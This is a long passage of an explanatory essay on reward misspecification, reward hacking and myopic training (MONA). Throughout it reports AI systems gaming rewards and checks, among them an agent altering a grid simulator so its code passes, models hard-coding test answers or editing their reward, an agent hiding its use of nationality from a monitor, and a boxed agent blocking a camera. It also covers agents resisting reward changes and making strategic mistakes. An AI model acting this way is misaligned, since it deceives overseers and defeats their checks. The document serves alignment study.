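Let V₀ be the best expected true reward of any uninformed policy. Let the baseline b be the capable agent's expected true reward under the best uninformed reward function, plus half the standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below the *catastrophe threshold* T, which can be any number from b to V₀. Catastrophic performance is therefore clearly worse than that of an agent that does nothing useful. Whether it is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense depends on T and on what the rewards represent.

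Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It receives reward for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent relaxes the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, which leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that submitted random code, by contrast, would rarely get a change accepted. The operator could correct this reward once someone spotted the flaw, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

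### How much a safe reward must specify

The first theorem also uses the *attainability* of an outcome. This is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that these rewards are independent of which results the environment makes possible. If the agent's expected true reward is at least T, then the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

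bits ≥ (1/p) × [ T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b)) ]

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When b is small, the expression in square brackets is roughly T times the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Because any one safe outcome may be unattainable in the agent's actual environment, the designer has to supply a contingency plan, which is a list of safe outcomes that the agent goes through until it finds one it can attain. If each has a probability p of being attainable, the agent has to go through 1/p of them on average.

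With T = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the bracket equals 3.98 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, the proxy must contain about 4 billion bits.

That is half a gigabyte, which is easy to store but hard to collect. Suppose a person answers one yes-or-no question every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The table shows how many person-years the required bits would take, assuming, generously, that each answer gives a full bit of new information.

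| Highest attainability | Minimum bits | Storage | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4 million | 0.5 megabytes | 5.5 |
| One in a billion | 4 billion | 0.5 gigabytes | 5,500 |
| One in a trillion | 4 trillion | 0.5 terabytes | 5.5 million |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 500 terabytes | 5.5 billion |

At one in a billion, a rich company could pay for the answers. It might not need all of them, since a reward model can also learn about people's wishes from existing text. At one in 10¹⁵, most of the world's population would have to answer questions for a year.

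Attainability (p) matters much more than the baseline (b). Reducing b a thousandfold, to one in a million, raises the bracketed term only from 3.98 to about 9 bits, whereas reducing p a thousandfold multiplies the whole requirement by a thousand.

Marklund and colleagues give far larger figures for the coding agent, suggesting that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. This seems to overstate the requirement. Writing out an entire history may take terabytes, but the theorem concerns only the bits needed to pick out a safe one. If one history in a thousand were safe, picking one out would take about ten bits. For this to take a terabyte, safe histories would have to be almost unimaginably rare. They may be very rare, but we can't infer how rare from the length of a history.

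### When similar outcomes are equally good

The first theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help in guessing the reward of any other. Real preferences don't fit this assumption, since a person who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday too.

The second theorem allows for some generalisation. It divides outcomes into groups, with equal true rewards within each group and independent rewards across groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this makes the requirement manageable. They give the example of a deterministic environment where all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. A group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, so the minimum number of bits doesn't change.

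That assumption can easily fail. Suppose the grid's records include whether it rained on each of thirty days, with even odds each day. The agent can't influence the weather, so no complete outcome has an attainability above about one in a billion. With the same T and b as before, the first theorem would require over 4 billion bits. But if people don't care which days were wet, we can group outcomes that differ only in the weather. The agent can bring about a group whatever the weather, so p may rise to 1 and the minimum may fall to about four bits. The same holds if the weather is fixed in advance but unknown to the designer, because the agent can still be certain of bringing about an outcome in the group, even though those with the wrong weather are impossible.

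If the minimum is four bits, the theorem no longer shows the task to be hard, though four bits may not be enough. The answer for a real agent depends on how many details people care about and how reliably a capable agent could bring about some broad kind of good outcome. Nobody has measured either. A very capable agent could presumably keep a grid running in many different ways, so at least some broad kinds of outcome would be highly attainable.

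Treating preferences as independent of what is possible raises a related problem. In the model, an uninformed policy does well only because doing nothing tends to leave a good world in place. People have already arranged much of that world to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of what they want. An agent could learn from that evidence, but the model has the designer fix the reward before the agent sees the environment.

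### A little optimisation can help

The third theorem is about less capable agents. It starts with a mixture of policies that look equally good to someone with no information. The agent then shifts probability towards policies with high proxy reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original mixture. If f(π) is the expected proxy reward of policy π and P₀(π) its original probability, then its new probability is proportional to

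P₀(π) × exp(λ f(π))

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the mixture is unchanged, and as λ grows the agent puts more weight on the policy in it that has the highest proxy reward.

Suppose there are a million policies. For all but one, the proxy reward equals the true value, which is 0.6 for about half of them and 0.4 for the rest. The remaining policy has a true value of 0 but a proxy reward of 1.

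| λ | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.03 |

Moderate pressure shifts probability from the worse half to the better half while the disastrous policy remains too rare to matter, but strong pressure makes that policy almost certain. Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. They prove that there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can communicate. The only condition is that some policies in the original mixture sometimes turn out better than others.

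In the proof, the proxy is a faint copy of the true reward plus independent random noise. The first small increase in λ raises the expected true value because, on average, the noise favours no policy over another. The theorem doesn't extend to every proxy, since even slight optimisation may make things worse if a proxy's errors consistently favour bad policies. It also doesn't show how a designer would find the right λ for a real agent, which is a practical problem for any method of limiting optimisation.

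### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

The 2026 theorems concern rewards that depend only on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call these *consequentialist*, in contrast to *deontological* objectives, such as imitating what people do, which evaluate the agent's actions directly. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also gives a high reward to any terrible method that produces the same measured result.

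Silver and Sutton want to use measured results as rewards, and such rewards are consequentialist. They object that scoring an agent's actions limits it to strategies its raters can appreciate, but the 2026 paper gives a reason to accept that limit.

The difference arises partly because an agent can't always attain a given outcome. The outcome may depend on weather, markets or other people, so the designer has to plan for many cases. If actions are scored instead, the agent can take whichever available action has the highest score, and no further contingency plan is needed. Scoring actions still isn't safe in general, because someone has to judge each action correctly, and an agent that maximised its total score over a long run might steer towards situations where high scores were easy to get.

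### Rewards that change and agents that stop learning

The theorems also assume that the reward stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues agree that fixing the reward is not the best way to build an agent. A designer could instead watch what the agent does and correct it, or the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose wish also applied to his food and his daughter. A genie that knew it might have misunderstood could have asked whether he meant to include food.

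Such questions reduce how much the designer must specify in advance, because the agent can ask about cases as they arise, but none of the three theorems shows how many questions would be enough. The agent also has to treat the answers as evidence about the true reward, as in an assistance game.

Another limit is that the systems companies build now often aren't explicitly maximising anything when people use them. Developers often train a system with reinforcement learning, stop before it has fully optimised its reward, and then release it with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, but this claim is about what would happen if a sufficiently capable agent maximised such an objective. They leave open when a frozen system would be safe. The paper doesn't seem to have any published responses yet, so other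 researchers have still to test its assumptions.

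## The view that optimal policies say little about trained systems

The arguments about tampering and power all assume an agent that finds the best policy for its reward, or comes close. Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorems are about optimal policies, came to think that trained systems differ enough from such an agent to undermine most arguments that assume optimality.

### What a reward does during training

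In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather have its reward button pressed than have the rubbish put away. Turner thinks training is unlikely to produce an agent whose main aim is reward. He mainly discusses *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network's policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

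The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, lets the network act, records the return G that followed each action, and changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigned to action a in state s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and α sets the step size. The return appears only as a multiplier that determines how strongly the procedure reinforces what the network just did, and the network need not receive it as an input or represent it. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" implies that the agent must like it.

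Turner gives the example of someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led the person to eat it, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see friends. If the person had instead been thinking about activating their reward circuitry, the reward would have strengthened that thought and made them slightly more of a reward optimiser. Turner therefore accepts that there is a route to reward-seeking, but denies that reward creates thoughts about reward where there were none.

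Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a cleaning robot puts rubbish in the bin, and the robot later works out what the button does. It could seize the button, but its motives so far concern rubbish. It can foresee that pressing the button repeatedly would make it stop caring about rubbish, so by its present aims it should leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, remarks that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its aims. That could be just as dangerous for people, even though the robot isn't seeking reward.

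Turner rejects the objection that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that want reward. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who make genetic fitness their goal. Selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for whatever always comes with reward in training. If the rubbish is always in a blue room, he sees no reason to expect the robot to learn to seek reward rather than blue walls.

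### What the convergence theorems assume

Some learning algorithms provably reach an optimal policy. *Value iteration*, for example, guesses the value of every state, then repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, so that each pass carries the value of a distant reward one step further back. Turner imagines a drug on the other side of the world that would bring a person an enormous reward. After enough passes, its value reaches the person's present state, and the optimal policy is to travel there and take it.

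People can decline to do this because they don't learn under the theorem's conditions. Value iteration needs a full description of the environment, including the drug. An algorithm that learns by trial and error has a comparable guarantee only if it keeps trying every action in every state. A real agent that did so would soon destroy itself, so a sensible agent refuses to, and Turner concludes that we can learn nothing about such an agent from the theorems.

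The first warehouse robot, which earned a point for every put-down, shows how much depends on exploration. Suppose it makes its honest rounds but, after each delivery, lifts the parcel again with probability q. At γ = 0.9, one extra lift and drop raises its return by about 0.5. If a single parameter controls this choice, REINFORCE pushes that parameter towards lifting by an average of about

0.5 × q(1 − q)

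for each time the robot faces the choice. At q = 0 there is no push, however much the robot is missing. When q is small, the time until lifting becomes the usual choice is roughly proportional to 1/q, so a robot that lifts once in a million deliveries needs about a thousand times as long as one that lifts once in a thousand. The optimum does attract the learner in this example, but a training run may end long before it gets there.

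An agent that understands its own training could also deliberately avoid exploration. Turner describes an agent that has learned to value raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and could enter a maze for a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries instead of raspberries, it can stay out of the maze and avoid that update. A critic replied that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, would go for the blueberry. Turner and the critic predict different behaviour, and which prediction is right probably depends on whether the agent plans by predicted reward or by aims it has already learned.

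### Two kinds of child

Turner objects to the plan of perfecting an objective and then getting an AI to care only about it. In CHAI's summary, he argues that every step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. His story of a mother with a badly behaved son shows what could go wrong if the last step succeeded.

In one version, a mother gets her son to value working hard and behaving well. In the other, he cares only about plans that she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. At first both boys act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her opinion of any plan that involves spending time near the gym. The second boy learns this and studies a little less. As he becomes far more intelligent, he discovers that a strange sequence of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of his mother return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight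 or nine, which gives him every reason to write it. The first boy has no reason to look for such a plan, because it involves no hard work.

Turner thinks the second boy's problem arises with any goal, even making diamonds or petting dogs, because an agent that searches for the highest evaluation is searching for the evaluator's mistakes. Even if the evaluator were better, the agent would still be working against it.

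However, the first boy also has to recognise hard work when he considers a plan. If he searched every possible plan for the one that best fitted his concept of hard work, he might find one that fitted the concept without involving hard work. Turner accepts this for an agent with a learned concept of diamonds. He expects real agents to avoid the worst of this problem by considering fewer and more ordinary plans, as a researcher does when choosing between three projects. So the first boy's good behaviour depends partly on what he values and partly on his not searching exhaustively. Turner's argument implies that almost any criterion would fail for an agent that did.

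### The dispute over studying the optimum

Turner had earlier defended the study of optimal policies against Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. In a discussion of the power-seeking work, Ngo said that the optimal policy for a human would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproduction, presumably one that came with vast knowledge at birth. He argued that we can learn nothing from this about how people behave. He compared an optimal policy for a small, fully listed environment to a cheat sheet, which lets someone give the same answers as a skilled person without having the skill. He also said he could tell that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, wouldn't take over the world, even though he knew almost nothing about the game's optimal policy.

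Turner replied that he didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game but was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him force mate in two moves. He argued that, similarly, if people can see that being shut down is a poor plan for most goals, a superintelligent agent will see it too. He added that training pushes towards the optimum, so anyone whose proposal is unsafe at the optimum but safe in practice should have a strong explanation for the difference. Ngo answered that the convergence proofs cover almost none of the systems people use.

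Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right to call thinking about optimal policies misguided. He said he had been "very wrong" to disagree and that the error had made his work much less useful. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about an agent that plans for goals of its own, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

His earlier argument survives in that narrower form. Kasparov is predictable because we know that he wants to win. If a trained agent has long-term goals and plans well, we can predict much of what it does by working out good plans for those goals. The reward function helps us predict this only insofar as training gives the agent goals that resemble it. Checking whether the optimal policy is safe is also still useful to anyone who expects training to get closer to that policy over time, since a safe optimum rules out one way a proposal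 could fail. A proposal with a dangerous optimum may still be safe, but only for some other reason.

### Why training may select close proxies

Shortly after his essay, Turner asked what would happen to a highly capable agent if someone pressed its reward button whenever it made them smile. He thought the agent would have many separate tendencies that applied in different situations, such as telling a joke when someone was near. He didn't expect it to seize the button or paralyse the person's face into a smile, which were the usual answers.

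John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that training selects for compact policies as well as high reward. A large collection of special rules takes more parameters than a general problem-solver with a few simple aims. Those aims must also produce nearly optimal reward, or training would have selected a different policy. We can't tell whether the agent will pursue button presses, smiles or something similar, but Wentworth expected it to pursue a close proxy of the reward. He allowed that an agent might become dangerously capable before it achieved nearly optimal reward.

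Part of this disagreement was over wording. Turner objected that searching for a plan from scratch in every situation would waste computation, and that people don't do it. Wentworth answered that his problem-solver could store solutions and use rules of thumb, and Turner said this was roughly what he had meant by tendencies that depend on the situation. But they still disagreed about whether a few simple quantities can sum up the agent's aims. Wentworth's view implies that an agent in a new environment should pursue the same few things it pursued in training, while Turner's implies that its aims may change with its surroundings.

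Another critic argued more directly that training would favour systems that pursue reward itself. Once a system understands its situation, it will score higher by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because no grader is perfect. Suppose that on 2 of every 100 tasks the grader rejects correct work and accepts a particular kind of wrong answer. An agent that does every task properly earns 98 points, and one that predicts the grader earns 100. The second agent scores higher on ordinary tasks, so training can favour it even if it never discovers a remote reward button. Gradient descent might still fail to produce such an agent, but the critic thought the higher score was at least a strong initial reason to expect one.

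It is uncertain how soon 2 points in 100 would matter. A participant in the discussion with Wentworth suggested that successful habits tend to persist. If an early habit captured over 90 per cent of the possible reward, a new strategy that earned slightly more might not displace it.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends the argument from reward to a family of motives that all lead an agent to do whatever training favours. Reward-seeking is just one of these motives. An agent that tried to score well in training only as a means to some later goal would need extra reasoning, which might fade if it went unused. Fitness-seeking motives are far from certain, according to the post, because developers can make acceptable motives score almost as well. One way, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed.

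### Systems that plan

Turner concedes that AIXI would maximise its reward signal, because it is defined to, and would kill people. He denies that AIXI is the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning. Programs that search ahead while they run fall somewhere in between. AlphaZero explores a tree of possible moves and prefers those that lead to the best results, so it aims at winning without having to develop a separate motive. But it can't search to the end of most games, and where it stops, a neural network estimates the value of the position. Turner therefore doesn't expect such a program to maximise reward itself, and suspects that this depends on how much of its computation is search.

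The writer Gwern Branwen argues that the thesis fails even when restricted to policy-gradient methods, because these methods can train a network that learns and plans on its own. He imagines a machine with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one, which shows that reward was never this network's target.

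If the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the levers occasionally swap during training, the trained network may respond to a swap by changing levers after about five failures, with no change to its parameters. This is sensible if, for example, the better lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds against a recent swap start at 1,000 to 1. Each failure is four times as likely if a swap has happened, so five in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵, or 1,024, making a swap slightly more likely than not.

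This refutes any claim that a policy-gradient method can only train fixed habits, but it doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. On this machine, earning reward and doing the task are the same thing, so we can't tell from the network's behaviour there which motive it has. The network would presumably respond to a forged record of rewards as it does to a real one, but that doesn't tell us whether it would forge the record itself.

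### Reward hacking and Turner's reply

By 2025, language models were often getting high scores in ways their developers didn't want, for example by writing a program that contained the expected answers to its tests. Many people asked Turner whether this refuted his essay. In December 2025 he replied that people use "reward hacking" to mean both finding an unintended solution that scores well, which he calls *specification gaming*, and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He said only the second would count against his essay, and cited an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model changed its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

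Suppose the robot gets a point each time a scanner in the warehouse bay reads a fresh label, and every fresh label in training is on a newly delivered parcel. Three different motives would then earn the robot the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour later.

| Later situation | Wants parcels delivered | Wants labels scanned | Wants high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can print labels | Ignores the printer | Prints and scans labels | Prints and scans labels |
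| It can edit its stored reward | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Edits it |
| The designer wants to reward something else | May resist | May resist | Accepts if the new reward is as easy to earn |

Models that write expected answers into their programs are like a robot that prints labels. Their behaviour is evidence against the first motive but doesn't show whether they have the second or the third. In a review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi describes such cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, as real reward-seeking, while Turner classes the same model's shortcuts as specification gaming. They agree about what the model did and disagree only about what to call it. A designer would consider a robot that prints labels a failure under either description.

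Turner now thinks true reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a system would need to start seeking reward early in training, before it knew what reward was. Language models already know what reward is from reading about it, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. They have also read that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may come to imitate that stereotype. He also thinks developers could easily make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

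He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser without such help. He would concede if a published result showed a trained system choosing reward without the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and trying to influence the reward signal itself. This is a real prediction about behaviour, but it is narrow, because a model could seek good grades without interfering with the grading system, and that would not refute it. One respondent thought the evidence went against pure reward optimisers, but also thought that models were coming to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what graders reward than to what people mean.

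A milder version of Turner's thesis is that the definition of reward doesn't make it an agent's goal. Järviniemi agrees, and says he once made the mistake of thinking it did. Turner recounts challenging the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on this point at a workshop. Someone later suggested that Bengio had only been describing what the training procedure searches for. But Turner recalls Bengio predicting that trained agents would keep maximising reward in new situations, which would be a substantive disagreement.

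### Whether "aligned at the optimum" is well defined

Hubinger's test is whether every model that performs optimally on an objective is at least trying to do what people want. Several critics doubt that "performs optimally" is clear enough. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger says that the model must have the lowest possible loss (the score that training minimises) on all data it ever encounters. Ngo pointed out that a model encounters only finitely many inputs, so a memorised list of answers would meet this requirement.

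Hubinger replied that he includes the inputs a model receives after release. A list could not pass just by memorising the training data, because it would also need the right answers to questions nobody had yet asked. But the definition still ignores inputs the model never receives. Two lists could give identical answers to every question people actually ask, even if one also contained a dangerous answer to a question nobody ever asks. Whether that list is "trying to do what we want" does not affect what it actually does.

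The reward function may also have no clear value in situations its designer never considered. For example, it may be unclear whether parcels count if the warehouse robot copies itself to another building and delivers them there. One can extend the rule to include or exclude them, and the optimal policy may depend on that choice. Hubinger accepts that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases. A program that computes the reward will still output some number, but the optimal policy is then the one that maximises the program's output, which brings back the problem of tampering.

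A dispute about what to blame for a failure is easier to settle. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* gives the example of an AI that kidnaps someone. If the system is generally intelligent, we may expect its reward function to penalise kidnapping, so we blame the reward function. If the system is narrow, we expect it to learn from its limited task that kidnapping is out of bounds, so we blame the training. The post proposes deciding in advance which job belongs to the reward function and which to the training process. People who assign the blame differently would still predict the same kidnapping.

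### Whether prediction passes the test

One reading of "optimal" takes the ideal predictor to be one that, like AIXI, weighs every program that could have produced the data. Some of those programs may describe worlds whose intelligent inhabitants predict accurately for a while to gain influence, then give a false prediction when it matters most. On this reading, no objective that relies on prediction passes the test of whether its superintelligent optimiser would behave well. This includes imitating people, which requires predicting what they would do.

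A defender of prediction answered that such a predictor isn't optimal by Hubinger's definition, because its false prediction makes it less accurate. A model that answers every scientific question correctly has no room to work against people, since changing any answer would make it wrong. But nobody can tell beforehand whether a model is optimal or has only been accurate so far. The defender therefore classes the danger as a failure of inner alignment, though the danger remains under that name.

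The safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed about the label but saw other problems. If the objective were to do the best possible science, the optimal system would take over the world to get more computers and laboratories. Even a system that only answers questions might gain by influencing which questions it gets. Suppose one deliberate mistake adds 1 point of loss but leads users to ask ten easier questions, each with half a point less loss. The mistake lowers the total loss by 4 points, so it is optimal if "optimal" means the lowest total loss, but not if it means the best answer to each question as it comes.

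The defender preferred the second meaning because he thought ordinary training selects for it. Training updates the system against each wrong answer, whatever questions come next. Shah thought this might hold for the simplest training procedure, but not if developers also ran an outer loop that compared whole training runs and kept the settings with the best results. Here the two views do imply different behaviour, since on Shah's account such a loop could teach a system to make strategic mistakes.

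The defence also fails when a prediction influences the outcome. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. If it forecasts calm, they may leave their money in the bank. Either forecast would then be perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one an optimal system gives.

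## The view that the agent's planning horizon should be cut

Shah's question-answering system would gain nothing from a deliberate mistake if its training scored each answer separately. Some researchers want to build agents this way, choosing or training each action only for its immediate reward, which they call *myopic optimisation*. This amounts to setting γ to 0, so the agent has no reason to start a plan whose reward comes later. But an agent that ignores the future can't do much useful work unless its designers supply the foresight in some other way.

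### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. In his description, a person called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rates actions by the consequences he expects, so Arthur's behaviour can still serve long-term ends, but Hugh does the looking ahead. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the winning ones. Christiano accepted that the less capable of the two would limit the quality of Arthur's decisions.

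In return, Christiano expected errors to do less harm. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly too, and Hugh can notice this and correct it. An agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal has a reason to hide the problem. Hugh can also approve of changes to Arthur's design, or of a better overseer to replace himself. Christiano planned to start with weak agents and human overseers and strengthen both together.

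Even a well-informed overseer has to choose ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur can drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, or take a slightly longer road. He believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the road 0.01, so Arthur takes the bridge. If Hugh instead rates the road 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because the road is only slightly longer, its expected rating rises to about 0.995 and Arthur takes it.

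The boxed agent that Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2020 plans ahead, but only to the end of a short episode. It shares a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent's actions can affect the outside world only after it has no more reward to gain, and it has no reason to seek power there. Their result applies only once the agent has learned how its environment works, and it relies on an assumption about which explanations of its rewards the agent will favour. The agent still has a reason to manipulate the operator during the episode.

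### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a method for training neural networks. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, and the rewards for the following steps are r₁, r₂ and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

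r(s, a) + E[ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

whereas MONA favours the action with the highest

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A(s, a) is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements, or another AI system.

Approval looks like the shaping rewards that Ng and colleagues studied, which cancel only when a far-sighted agent adds them up over the whole run. A MONA agent never does this, so approval can determine which long-run plans it learns.

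If A is the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy, the MONA objective matches the Bellman equation and the agent acts optimally. If A is the next state's value under an expert's policy, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore produce agents that outperform the people they learn from.

However, "at least as well" refers to the measured reward, which may be faulty. Suppose the first warehouse robot has just made a delivery, and the overseer calculates A from the designer's own delivery round, with γ at 0.9. Crossing back to the store scores 2.12, but lifting the delivered parcel again scores 2.62, because the robot would then put it down for another point if it followed the designer's round. The MONA robot therefore lifts the parcel. An overseer who simply asked whether lifting a delivered parcel was useful would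 not approve. MONA can prevent the hack only if approval expresses what the overseer wants, and a forecast of the measured reward may not do that.

### Hacks that need several steps

Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack *single-step* if one undesired action receives a high reward. In a *multi-step* hack, an undesired strategy achieves a high return through at least two steps, all of them necessary and none enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Lifting and dropping the same parcel is a multi-step hack, because the lift earns nothing until the robot puts the parcel down.

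MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks, which are usually harder to detect. With several steps, an agent can first interfere with a sensor and then exploit the false readings. It can also reach situations that no person has seen and nobody knows how to judge. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. The reward in Go is exact, so a baffling move that wins is good. If the reward is imperfect, a baffling plan with a high return may be brilliant or may exploit an error, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

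In a post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the plans people can evaluate to the area under a spotlight. Many researchers are trying to widen the spotlight with better oversight. MONA instead removes the agent's incentive to pursue plans outside it, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise the bad ones there.

Farquhar and colleagues make this precise with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect each quantity to those it directly affects. An agent has a *control incentive* on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the state, which affects all later states and their rewards. All of those rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, only the immediate reward and the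 approval count, so it has a control incentive on those two rewards and on the state that directly produces them, but on nothing later.

The proof is short because the diagram already assumes that approval doesn't depend on later events. Under the theorem, the agent has no incentive to arrange high approval for its future actions, but it still has an incentive to influence its present approval, for example by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well.

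### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments that they designed to allow multi-step hacks. In the main comparisons, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the rewards for later steps also reinforced earlier actions.

In the coding environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

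After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had begun to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent's answer was eight characters shorter, which gained it 0.016 in reward under the length penalty. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents got more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests they hadn't seen.

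In the loan environment, the same model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on its summary. A separate model monitored the summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while an applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. The agent earned 1 for a matching decision and −1 otherwise, so without nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

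The MONA agent scored about that much, and the ordinary agent scored higher without triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the MONA agent's score stayed the same but the ordinary agent's fell sharply, which showed that the ordinary agent was using the forbidden attribute.

The monitor's penalty may not have taught the agent to hide its use of nationality. The researchers later found that they had accidentally reversed the penalty in one experiment, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training began.

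They also checked whether the agent's two steps worked together. Early in training, an unmodified copy of the model could use the ordinary agent's summaries nearly as well as the agent itself could. Later, the agent's decisions were considerably better than the copy's, so it had learned a strategy that depended on both steps.

The third environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera that watches the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes in.

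The second box brings another reward of 1, so blocking the camera increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Even if the hack took all 50 steps that an episode allows, the total would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while the intended behaviour always gets less than 1. An optimal far-sighted agent therefore blocks the camera whenever it has time to finish.

In this environment, the researchers could calculate policies directly and vary how many steps ahead the agent planned. For approval, they used the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box, sometimes with random errors added. An agent that planned one step ahead didn't learn to block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. When the approval was noisy, a somewhat longer horizon also helped the agent finish the task. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without hacking.

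The safe horizon was longer in a version where the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, because the agent had to look further ahead to see that the hack would increase its reward. But a designer who doesn't know what the hack is can't know how long it takes, and a more capable agent might find a quicker one.

Another run started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA training replaced this with the intended behaviour. The method can therefore remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as make it less likely to discover one.

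These results support the incentive argument, but only for short tasks with hacks that the researchers had anticipated. Both language-model tasks had two steps. One of the researchers said they had tried more realistic settings but found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. They also tried a series of auctions in which two agents could have colluded to keep prices low. Ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

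### Approval that depends on results

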